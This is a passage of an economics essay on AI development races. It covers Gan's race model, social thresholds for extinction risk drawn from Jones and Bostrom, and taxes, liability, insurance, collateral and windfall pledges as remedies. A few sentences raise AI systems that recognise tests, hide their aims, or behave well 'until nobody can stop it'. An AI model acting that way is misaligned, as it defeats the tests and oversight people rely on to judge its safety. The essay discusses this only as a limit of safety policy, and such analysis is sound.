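| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (a common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule, which binds every developer at once, would lengthen the takeoff from 18 months to 69. The rule cuts the share devoted to capability by a factor of more than 800, but the takeoff is only about four times as long. This is because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share eventually supports a lot of research.

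### Contest or hazard externality

The contest and the hazard externality multiply each other's effects, so the share of the gap that each explains depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the common rule's 6%. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33%, which leaves only 39% of the gap for the contest to explain. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the benefit of waiting will wait only if the full benefit is at least three times the advantage of speed, which includes the prize. Without the prize, that advantage is much smaller, so ignoring part of the benefit adds less risk.

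Gan repeated the calculation for a race with a 25% risk of catastrophe. The table gives each force's share of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule.

| Order of removal | Contest, 75% risk | Hazard externality, 75% risk | Contest, 25% risk | Hazard externality, 25% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest first | 91% | 9% | 69% | 31% |
| Hazard externality first | 39% | 61% | 20% | 80% |
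| Average of the two | 65% | 35% | 44% | 56% |

These shares depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. Gan took the three companies, the 18 months and the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also took from it the judgement that strict regulation would cut the risk to 40%, and used that to estimate how effective safety research is. Gan assumed the interest rate, the growth in computing power, the 5% spent on safety and a prize worth half the industry's value.

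Most importantly, Gan assumed that racing developers spend half of their computing power on capability, and then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to make an 18-month race rational, and how much slower the developers would go if they could choose together. It does not predict that such a race will happen.

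This also explains why the contest matters less at the lower risk. When the risk is 25%, a month's delay lowers the hazard by only 1.7%, so a weaker contest is enough to keep developers racing at the assumed pace. The weaker contest follows from assuming that pace, and nobody has observed it. Below a risk of about 12%, the interest rate and the hazard externality alone would push developers past that pace. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, but argues that the risk should be higher in a full-speed takeoff, which those forecasts don't assume.

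In this model, developers race harder when there are more of them, because each one takes into account a smaller share of the hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from. The risk is 53% with two developers and 81% with four or five. These figures assume that adding a developer does not increase the danger if the pace stays the same. If every new system brings its own hazard, developers may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated.

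### Who is left out

Gan's common rule sets the pace that is best for the developers as a group. It does not account for their customers' benefits or any losses outside the industry. In the ten-state example, two racers that decided together would count their own 1.62 of the 8.10 and leave out the 6.48 that falls on the bystanders.

Rivals are in the best position to make a developer take the rivals' losses into account, because they can threaten to speed up or offer to slow down in return. They also have reason to fear accidents far less severe than extinction. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry, and that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident could make the public lose trust in every company. A careful company might win customers from the careless one, but it would suffer too if the public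 turned against all of them.

Customers can ask for a lower price or a guarantee if a product might harm them, which gives its developer a reason to fix faults that affect only customers. Their requests give the developer much less reason to prevent a catastrophe that would also harm people who hadn't bought the product, because a customer who refuses it loses its benefits and remains exposed to nearly all of the danger.

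*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a smaller version of the problem, in which a company's AI system may let hackers in. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a break-in that would cost the company $10 million and outsiders, such as people whose records leak, another $5 million. The company counts an expected loss of $200,000, but the expected loss to everyone, including the company, is $300,000. The paper shows that a company may use less AI than it would without the risk and still use more than is best for everyone. So a developer that slows down because of a danger may not have slowed down enough.

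People in other countries cannot vote out the government that takes the risk, and they may have no court where they can sue. Even at home, it is hard to make a company pay for damage that nobody can trace to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. It gives the example of fake intimate images, whose victims suffer harms that the company doesn't.

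Future people cannot vote, sue or buy anything. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that AI companies already shift some environmental damage onto future generations, and that they do not consider the cost of catastrophic risk when deciding whether to release or enlarge models. The 8.10 in the example covers only the ten states' own losses, so the social cost is higher if later generations' losses also count.

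The people most exposed to a technology are often not the ones responsible for its safety. Airline passengers, for example, don't inspect the engines. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, notes that other dangerous industries deal with this through mandatory standards, enforcement and liability. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks they considered at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if AI development carried on as usual. They counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, so we can't infer much from these estimates about the chance of extinction.

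### Safety as a public good

A developer that slows down protects everyone, including people who give up nothing in return. Economists call such a benefit a public good and expect people to provide too little of it, because each can enjoy what the others provide.

In Gan's model, one developer may achieve little by slowing down alone. If one of the three slows to the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction that all three would achieve by keeping to that pace.

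The temptation to rely on others depends on how people's efforts combine. Suppose ten households share a firebreak, a strip of cleared land that protects their village. Each can widen its own stretch for $600. If all ten do, each household's expected losses from fire fall by $1,000.

If protection depends on the total area cleared, a household that widens its stretch saves itself only $100, so nobody does the work, although all ten households would gain if everyone did.

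In the weakest-link case, the fire gets through at the narrowest point, so a household whose nine neighbours have finished their work can save $1,000 by spending $600. It has no reason to shirk, because the neighbours' work is useless to it without its own.

In the best-shot case, the largest single effort protects everyone. Suppose one $600 water pump would protect the village as much as the wider firebreak would. Any household would gain by buying the pump, but would gain more if a neighbour bought it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested these three arrangements in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and, as theory predicts, found the least free riding in the weakest-link case and the most in the best-shot case.

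In Polborn's model of AI developers, the one with the loosest restrictions sets the risk for all. This makes the model a weakest-link case, which helps explain why careful outcomes can be stable in it.

But one participant with less to lose can make a weakest-link arrangement fail. Suppose one household has a cheaper house and would save only $500 by widening its stretch. It won't spend $600 to do that, so the others would waste their money by widening theirs. Nine households each miss out on $1,000 of protection because the tenth would lose $100 by widening its stretch. In an AI race, the weakest link may be the developer that fears a catastrophe least or wants the prize most. Unlike the household, that developer can win something by being careless.

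A weakest-link arrangement also becomes more likely to fail as more participants join. If each participant is 95% likely to do its part, independently of the others, the chance that all of them will is 86% with three participants and 60% with ten.

AI probably falls between the weakest-link case and the one where efforts add up. A single uncontrolled system might cause a catastrophe, but each developer's care still helps if the systems fail independently. If the second racer in the ten-state example made its system perfectly safe, the total risk would be 10% instead of 19%. It could reduce the remaining risk only by changing what the first racer did.

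### Benefits that fall on others

Developers also do good that they aren't paid for. Pigou thought scientific research was the most important example, because useful discoveries often grow out of it in unexpected ways. Many inventions are also profitable for their makers only briefly, since competitors copy them and prices fall.

If one developer found a reliable way to keep AI systems under control and published it, every other developer could use it, so each may hope that someone else will pay for safety research. A developer still has some reason to do the research, because safer models are easier to sell and an accident at a rival could kill the developer's own staff. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to share information and collaborate, even with competitors where necessary. It also notes that existing methods could have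 prevented many recent AI incidents, so new research will do little good unless developers have a reason to use it.

In Gan's model, if all developers published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the pace set by the common rule. The contest would disappear because nobody could get ahead. The hazard externality would disappear too, because a developer that worked faster would speed up everyone's progress equally and would no longer get the whole benefit of its speed while bearing only part of the hazard. In practice, developers publish late and keep some findings private. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use anything published, and treats the danger as AI escaping control rather than people misusing it.

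Useful products can make up for some added risk. Suppose the second racer's system would bring each of the ten states an extra benefit, such as better medicines, if there were no catastrophe. The ten together would gain from the second racer's entry only if this benefit were worth more than 1 to each state, which is as much as victory is worth to a racer. The benefit includes only what the entrant adds, so if the first racer would have developed the same medicines a year later, the entrant's contribution is one year of earlier treatment.

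## How much risk a whole society would accept

A principal that accepts some risk of catastrophe isn't necessarily doing so at other people's expense. A village might let the farmer burn stubble on a dry day, for example, if the harvest fed everyone and the ditch almost always stopped the fire. The social threshold is the highest risk worth taking when everyone's gains and losses count. If it is lower than the principal's own threshold, the principal is accepting risk at other people's expense.

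To find how much risk a society would accept, economists imagine a planner who decides for everyone. The planner has no rival to beat, but may still accept some risk in return for economic growth, longer lives or protection from other threats.

### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how much risk of human extinction a planner would accept in exchange for faster economic growth. An economics journal published the paper in 2024.

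Jones measures how good a year of life is by its utility, which is zero for the dead and rises with consumption, c:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ).

The curvature, γ, determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The constant ū makes living better than dying. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c.

Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. If average consumption is set to 1, utility today is 6 at both curvatures in the table, which is calculated from the formula.

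| Consumption compared with today | Utility, γ = 1 | Utility, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 6 | 6 |
| 2 times | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 times | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 55 times | 10 | 6.98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 7 |

With γ = 2, unlimited wealth would add only a sixth to the utility people already have, so a planner won't risk much to get it.

Suppose that an AI system either kills everyone at once, with probability δ, or raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year for good. The planner should use it if (1 − δ) times the total future utility with AI is greater than the total without it. The cutoff is therefore

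δ* = 1 − (total without AI) / (total with AI).

Jones discounts future years at 2%, half of it for mortality and half for impatience, after allowing for births. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. The constant 7 adds up to 7/0.02, or 350, over all future years. The planner subtracts the total of the 1/c terms, which shrink as consumption grows. That total is 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 25, without AI and 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or 8.3, with it. This leaves 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

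With γ = 1, the total is 6/0.02 + g/0.02², where g is the growth rate. The total is 350 without AI and 550 with it, so the cutoff is 36%.

Jones also considers a danger that lasts as long as people use the AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Another year is worth it while the growth rate times the value of extra consumption exceeds the risk times the value of being alive, or

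u(c) / (c × u′(c)) < g/δ,

where u′(c) is the utility of a little more consumption. The left side is the value of a year of life as a multiple of consumption. It is 6 today, and the right side is 10. With γ = 1, the planner uses the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, at a total risk of 33%. With γ = 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years and a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, the right side falls to 5 and the planner never starts, whichever curvature is right.

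Jones made up the annual risks, and nobody can measure γ for wealth on this scale. Economists mostly use values above 1. With γ = 1, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, a result Jones finds unappealing.

### Longer lives

AI that could greatly speed up growth might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones supposes that it cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives Jones's cutoffs for a one-time risk, using 1.01 as the lowest curvature.

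| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and halved mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and halved mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When utility is more sharply curved, longer lives matter far more than wealth. A fourth television adds little to a year of life, but a second century of life adds nearly as much as the first, apart from discounting. Jones points out that longer life and lower extinction risk are in the same units, because avoiding death from cancer gives a person the same benefit as avoiding death from AI.

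The high cutoffs apply only if the cures depend on taking the risk. If safer, specialised AI could find the same cures a few years later, the planner would be taking the risk only to get them a few years earlier.

### Paying to reduce the risk

A planner who would rather accept a 1% risk than give up AI should still pay to reduce it. US government agencies value an average American life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

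In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones turned this into a spending rule. In the main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a decade. Safety spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. By comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

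Spending nothing can also be best. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar in the main example buys about three dollars' worth of safety. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, that dollar would buy only 30 cents' worth. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks between zero and 2%. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero. Jones told Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is. The weakest input is how much safety the money would buy, since nobody has tried spending anything like these sums.

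### Adopting AI slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also let the planner adopt a technology one sector of the economy at a time. They had in mind harms such as disinformation and cyberattacks, which people would survive but might not be able to reverse.

In their numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of turning out to have disastrous uses. If it does, people find out after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using it can't go back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, so by their formula the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

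The planner therefore starts with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and adds others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if output from the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society should adopt a better technology more slowly, partly because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, where a short delay at the start makes little difference. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces.

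Firms that count only part of the damage adopt AI too early. In one of the paper's examples, a firm counts damage worth twice its sector's output when the true damage is four times that output. With growth of 2.6%, the formulas imply that firms would finish adopting about 12 years before the planner would. Firms may also start with the wrong uses, because a use of AI that is disastrous for democracy can be profitable for a social media company.

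In this model, people learn about the technology's harms as time passes, no matter how few sectors use it. If harms appear only when the technology is used, people learn less by waiting, and it could be better to try it early in a few sectors where mistakes are easy to undo. Acemoglu and Lensman leave that case to later research.

### People alive today

A much higher threshold comes from Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which counts only people who are already alive. On average they have about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases the average person's remaining years when

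(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. If it added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%.

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who could have risky surgery now or wait for a better surgeon. Suppose a year of safety research would cut the risk of launching AI from 20% to 15%. About 2.5% of people would die of other causes in that year, so a person's chance of living to benefit rises from 80% to 82.9%, and waiting is worthwhile. If a second year would cut the risk only from 15% to 14%, the chance would fall from 85% to 83.9%, so launching would be better.

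Bostrom expects researchers to make the fastest progress on safety once they have the finished system to study. In many of the paper's scenarios, it is therefore best to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. A badly designed pause could do harm, for example by pushing the work into secret military programmes.

Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. The paper allows for this by making additional years worth less to people who already expect many, but this adjustment alone would lower the 97% cutoff only to about 93%. Someone who would refuse the coin toss almost regardless of the reward should have a much lower cutoff, and should also doubt Jones's figures for halved mortality.

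### People not yet born

In *full speed ahead*, Häggström objected to Bostrom's single-minded focus on people alive today. In a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a user of the forum LessWrong defended that focus, arguing that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, not about descendants born centuries from now.

A small change to Bostrom's formula can show how much depends on this. Count the remaining lives of everyone alive today as 1 without superintelligence and 35 with it, since 1,400 is 35 times 40. Suppose future people's lives are worth F in total, and are equally good whether the launch happens now or after everyone alive today has died. Launching now is then better when

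(1 − x)(35 + F) > 1 + F, or x < 34 / (35 + F).

If F is zero, the cutoff is 97%. If F is 1,000, it is 3.3%.

Concern for future people can also be a reason to take the risk. Suppose that without superintelligence there is a 10% chance that a war or an engineered pandemic will end humanity, and that superintelligence would prevent this. With F at 1,000, the cutoff rises from 3.3% to about 13%. Someone who cares mostly about the future should therefore compare the danger from AI with the dangers AI would remove, counting only those that people couldn't remove more safely.

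Jones found that giving more weight to the future lowers the cutoff towards zero when AI only makes people richer. When AI also halves mortality, the cutoff can rise above 90%, even with a curvature of 3. This is partly because Jones holds the birth rate constant while deaths fall, so the population grows faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, Jones's planner accepts at most a 50% risk in exchange for doubling life expectancy.

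### People who refuse the risk

Nobody can opt out of a risk of human extinction the way a heart patient can refuse surgery. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch of superintelligence. If it added 20 years of life, a person with 10 years left should accept a risk of up to 67%, and a person with 60 years left no more than 25%. In Jones's model of a continuing risk, with γ = 2 and a 2% annual danger, the average American would never start using the AI, but someone who consumed half as much would.

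The social threshold therefore depends on how a society settles such disagreements. Suppose five villagers, who would each lose the same amount by dying, accept risks of up to 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%. If all of them must agree, the limit is 1%, while a majority would accept up to 5%. A planner who adds up their gains and losses would accept up to 11%, because the villager who accepts 30% stands to gain enough to offset the others' expected losses. At an 8% risk, the planner would go ahead even though three of the five would refuse.

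Requiring everyone's consent would let one person veto roads, dams and air travel, all of which kill some people who never agreed to them. It would also harm those who want the technology. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and some of them would have accepted the risk.

The comparison with roads has limits. A driver who endangers others accepts a similar danger from them, and a court can make a careless driver pay the victim's family. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. A government could compensate people in advance, but at Jones's price of $100,000 per person for a 1% risk, compensating every American would cost more than the country's annual GDP.

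The planner's calculations also leave out how a risk is spread across people. In Bostrom's formula, a 97% chance that everyone dies has the same value as a certainty that 97% of people die so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would call the second policy mass murder. Someone who thinks it is wrong to kill people for others' benefit has a reason to reject a high cutoff even if the average person would gain, though that reason is weaker when everyone has the same chance of dying and of benefiting.

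### When nobody knows the probability

A planner who must decide once can use the average of the possible risks, as a developer can, but the average is a poor guide if more evidence will arrive. Bostrom considers a planner who thinks a system's risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. The average is 50%. Suppose the system's chance of failing a safety test equals its risk, so that a system with a 20% risk fails one time in five. One pass lowers the average to about 20%, and a second lowers it to about 12%. Bostrom concludes that the planner should choose a rule for responding to evidence rather than a launch date.

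A pass would say much less about a system that can recognise when it is being tested.

Some people would ignore probabilities and avoid the worst plausible outcome. This rule gives no clear answer unless one choice avoids every plausible route to extinction. Never building superintelligence would avoid the risk of extinction from it, but could leave humanity exposed to a pandemic that only AI could stop.

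### Putting a value on extinction

Jones values extinction by adding up what each person loses, so a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people find extinction worse than the sum of these losses, because it also ends every family, culture and project that people expected to outlive them.

A planner can treat extinction as worse than the sum of the individual losses but still finite. If it is ten times as bad, then with γ = 2 the cutoff for faster growth falls from 4.9% to 0.5%, and the cutoff for faster growth with halved mortality falls from 29% to 3.9%. The factor of ten is arbitrary. The $10 million value of a life comes from people's choices about small personal risks, such as taking a dangerous job for higher pay, and is little guide to how much they would pay to keep humanity going.

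### How racing changes the comparison

Jones remarked at the end of the 2025 paper that AI laboratories' actions have huge externalities, but did not measure them. The same model can give a rough estimate of the gap between the risk a company leader would accept and the risk society would accept. Suppose an ordinary person's future is worth 100 without AI, and faster growth from safe AI adds 5.1 when γ = 2. Suppose also that the leader of an AI company gets this same benefit and values coming first at 20. One leader's prize hardly changes the total for humanity. The table gives the risk thresholds when no rival is building AI.

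| Effects of AI | Social threshold | Leader's private threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth | 4.9% | 20% |
| Faster growth and halved mortality | 29% | 38% |
| Faster growth, with extinction ten times as bad as the individual losses | 0.5% | 20% |

If AI brings only growth, humanity is worse off when the leader goes ahead at a risk of 5% to 10%, the range of AI researchers' median estimates. If AI also doubles life expectancy, and no safer option would, humanity gains on average, at least if extinction counts as no worse than the deaths it involves. So Carlier and Davidson's claim that humanity loses does not hold for every principal who knowingly takes the risk.

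Building a risky AI is easier to defend when a rival is already building one. Suppose the rival's system carries a 10% risk and would bring the same growth as the leader's. Joining the race gives the leader an even chance at the prize, and for that the leader would accept adding up to 7.8 percentage points to the risk. A planner would accept no added risk from a second system that offers nothing new, even if the planner would accept a 29% risk to have AI at all.

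A developer can also do harm at a risk below the social threshold, because that threshold compares using AI now with never using it. Suppose AI brings only growth, a leader's system has a 4% risk, and a year of further work would halve it. Waiting would be worth about 1.9 to each person, after allowing for the later start. But if waiting would also cut the leader's chance of coming first by 25 percentage points, the leader would lose about 5 by waiting, and so launches now. Humanity is then better off than without AI, but worse off than if the leader had waited.

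## Taxes, liability and agreements that could close the gap

A government could make the leader wait by charging it for the harm that an early launch does to everyone else. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Pigou, who proposed the idea. A factory that is taxed on every tonne of smoke will clean up whenever cleaning costs less than the tax, and the government doesn't need to know how the factory does it.

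### A charge equal to the harm

In the ten-state example, the second racer gains 0.09 by joining, and the risk it adds imposes a loss of 7.29 on the other nine states. If it had to pay 7.29 to join, it would expect to lose 7.20, so it would stay out.

The same charge can fail to keep the second racer out when its system is safer, because the charge covers the added risk but not the prize taken from the first racer. Suppose the second racer's system would add only half a percentage point of risk. Joining still brings it 0.90 from the contest, and it now loses only 0.045 from the added risk, for a gain of 0.855. The other nine states together lose 0.405 from the added risk. After paying a charge equal to that loss, the second racer is still 0.45 ahead, so it joins. But its 0.90 came from the first racer, so the ten states together are 0.45 worse off. To keep the second racer out, a government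 would also have to tax away the contest gain or make the prize smaller.

The government also has to know how much risk the system adds. If the racer in the original example persuaded the tax authority that it added 0.1 percentage points instead of nine, it would pay only 0.081 and still join.

A charge of 7.29 is more than the second racer could gain, since winning is worth only 2 more to it than losing. If the charge is due in advance, it works as a ban. If it is due only after a catastrophe, as damages usually are, the second racer would owe 9 to each of nine states, or 81, when the catastrophe had just ruined it too.

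### Injurers who cannot pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed people who are judgment-proof, meaning they have too little money to pay what a court orders. He found that they take too little care and engage in dangerous activities too often, because they would not have to pay for any harm beyond their own wealth.

Suppose a court would make the farmer pay for the whole village's losses after a runaway fire. The expected damages are $100,000, far more than the buyer's contract is worth. But if the farmer would have only $150,000 left after the fire, the expected payment is 1% of that, or $1,500. Burning the stubble still gains the farmer $1,450 on average, so the farmer does it. The farmer would also pay at most $3,500 to remove the danger, although removing it is worth $102,000 to the village as a whole.

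An AI company is in the farmer's position for any large disaster. American agencies value a life at $10 million. At that value, an accident that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion, which no company could pay. Human extinction would leave nobody to sue or pay, so the threat of damages does less to prevent it than to prevent smaller disasters.

### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

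Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts use punitive damages to deter developers from risking disasters they could never pay for. When an AI system causes an accident that people survive, the court would add damages for the larger disaster that the developer had risked.

Suppose a system has a 1% chance of an accident that costs outsiders $100 million, and a 0.01% chance of a catastrophe that costs them $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 million from the accident and $100 million from the catastrophe. If the accident happens, a court orders the developer to pay $100 million in compensation and $10 billion in punitive damages. Before deploying the system, the developer therefore expects to pay 1% of $10.1 billion, or $101 million, which equals the total expected harm.

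This only works if there is an accident to punish. A system that behaves well until nobody can stop it would cause no accident while a court could still act. The developer could also cut the chance of the smaller accident to 0.1% and do nothing about the catastrophe. Its expected liability would then fall by 90%, unless courts responded by making the penalty ten times larger.

Courts would also struggle to set the penalty. A jury would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, with experts on each side giving very different figures. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. In the example, punitive damages are a hundred times the compensation. A developer that couldn't pay the $10.1 billion would again be judgment-proof.

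### Compulsory insurance

Weil would therefore also require developers to carry insurance. An insurer that might have to pay $10 billion has a reason to inspect the developer, charge more for careless work and refuse to cover some systems. The developer would pay for the risk through its premiums, before any accident.

Shavell's work suggests that insurance makes people more careful if the insurer can see how careful they are and prices the policy accordingly. If the insurer can't, an AI developer pays the same premium however careful it is, and may take less care than it would with its own money at stake. The insurer would need to judge whether a model was hiding its aims, which the developer's own engineers may be unable to do.

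Every policy also has a limit. An insurer that can lose at most $10 billion has no more financial reason to prevent a $10 trillion disaster than a $10 billion one, and it would never receive a claim after an extinction. Governments tend to compromise, as the US did for nuclear power with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which makes reactor operators carry insurance but caps what the industry has to pay. Insurance for AI could do a lot to prevent break-ins and survivable accidents, but it would reduce the risk of extinction only to the extent that the same precautions also prevent extinction.

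### A deposit before deployment

If nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe, a government could require the money up front. Tan proposes that a player post collateral with an independent custodian before deploying a system. The player would forfeit the collateral if it deployed the system without a safety certificate from an outside body, even if nothing went wrong.

In the earlier version of Tan's model, a system had a 90% chance of working, deploying it cost 9, and a catastrophe cost each of the two players 900. A player preferred to deploy before its rival whenever the system was worth more than 10. The two players together would gain only if it was worth more than 210, because a catastrophe would cost them 1,800 in total.

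Tan finds that collateral of 1,800, twice one player's loss, raises the first limit from 10 to 210. The player that deploys then faces all of the harm, while the rival that waits loses nothing extra, so the catastrophe no longer cancels out when a player compares deploying with waiting.

In Tan's equations, the player loses the collateral only if the system fails, which happens 10% of the time, but under the written proposal the player loses it whenever it deploys without a certificate. Under that rule, a deposit of 180 would deter the player just as well. That makes the scheme much more practical, although 180 is still more than three times the value of the system in the earlier example.

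It also makes the scheme depend on the certificate being right. A player with a certified but dangerous system gets its deposit back, and developers already have trouble testing models that can tell when they are being tested. Tan accepts that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that a smaller deposit still helps. Under the original rule, collateral of 90 would raise the limit from 10 to 20. Tan also admits that a player might choose to lose its deposit if losing the race meant losing control of its future.

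### Sharing the prize

Developers have less reason to hurry if the prize for deploying first is smaller. In Tan's model, a rival that deploys second gets nothing, but an agreement could give it a share. With the same numbers, the two players avoid deploying too early only if the second to deploy gets at least 47.6% of the value. Giving it a quarter raises the limit only from 10 to 20, which is not nearly enough.

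The share has to be so close to half because the catastrophe has cancelled out, so only the gap between first and second place drives the race. But with an exactly equal split, each player would rather the other bear the deployment cost of 9, and a safe and useful system might go unused while they waited. Tan would accept some such delay because the loss from it is finite.

*The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes a voluntary pledge under which a company that earned extraordinary profits from AI, measured against the size of the world economy, would owe part of them to the common good. A signatory should always gain by earning more, and it should make small payments as it approaches the profit threshold to show that it means to comply. It must also stay competitive with companies that haven't signed, because otherwise the pledge would give them an advantage in the race.

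*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such a pledge to Armstrong and colleagues' race model. It finds that the pledge can reduce the danger by spreading the gains, though how much depends on how the losers view the donations.

Suppose five teams race without knowing anyone's capability, µ is 2, and a team gets nothing if a rival wins. The risk of disaster is 60%, as before. Now suppose the winner must give half of its prize to causes that every team values as highly as its own profits. Losing is now half as good as winning, so enmity falls from 1 to 0.5 and the risk falls to 20%. But if the teams don't care about the causes, the winner gets half as much and the losers still get nothing. Each team faces the same trade-off between winning and safety as before, and the risk stays at 60%. A smaller prize would make them more careful if they had something to lose in a disaster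 besides the prize, as most companies do.

Companies may sign a windfall clause because a windfall seems unlikely. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* notes that a firm could then find it reasonable to pledge even the whole windfall. But once a windfall is close, the company about to receive it could keep a great deal of money by breaking its pledge. If its AI has also made it more powerful than the courts, nobody could hold it to the pledge.

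### Fewer developers or more resources

Governments can also influence how many developers there are and what they can afford. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting the same resources among more firms makes a race more dangerous, which is an argument for allowing mergers.

In the same model, the popular proposal to limit computer chips could backfire in an industry with only a few developers, because they might cut safety work along with everything else. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda suggested combining the two policies by limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This would give public help to a few powerful companies, which might use their position to raise prices or influence the government. Also, in Polborn's other model, extra rivals can make each developer more careful, so mergers might not always reduce the risk.

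Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see a possible role for a public AI project that puts safety before speed. UChicago Harris reports that such a project could offer a safer route to the technology and encourage private developers to be more cautious. This assumes that the government stays cautious, but a president who wanted to win a war or an election might make the project put speed first.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied a price rather than a quantity. Their developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Performance p and the odds s that a developer avoids a disaster are

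p = B × X_p^β and s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ),

where X_p and X_s are the computing power spent on each, and A and B are constants. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with computing power, and θ measures how much harder a more powerful system is to make safe.

For identical developers, more expensive computing power makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer buys four times as much computing power, divided in the same way as before. Its performance doubles. If θ is 2, its odds of avoiding a disaster halve, say from 9 to 1 down to 4.5 to 1, and its risk rises from 10% to about 18%. If θ is 0.5, the odds improve and the risk falls to about 7%. A tax on chips would therefore reduce the risk in the first case and increase it in the second. Nobody has measured θ for the most advanced systems.

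A subsidy to one developer can also work, but only if it is large. Jensen and colleagues found that making computing power cheap enough for a single developer can make the chance of disaster arbitrarily small, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend freely on safety. A small subsidy may increase the danger. Subsidising a developer that worries much more about safety than its rivals usually reduces the risk, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more worried often increases it.

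These results come from a model in which developers can't enter or leave the race, so we can infer little from them about whether a subsidy would attract newcomers. A government would also have to pick the right developer and then accept its dominance.

### A price or a limit

A government that wanted developers to slow down could tax speed or limit it directly. The choice matters most when the government makes a mistake. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman showed that a limit is safer than a tax when a small overshoot does a lot of damage.

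By the formulas in Gan's model of a three-developer race, a tax would have to take about 2.7% of a developer's expected stake for each month sooner that the developer arrived. Nearly all of this is needed to offset the contest. With the right tax, developers would accept a month's delay whenever it lowered the hazard by 0.25%, as they would under a common rule. If the tax were just 10% too low, they would accept a month's delay only if it lowered the hazard by about 1.05%, and the risk of catastrophe would be more than 12% instead of 6%.

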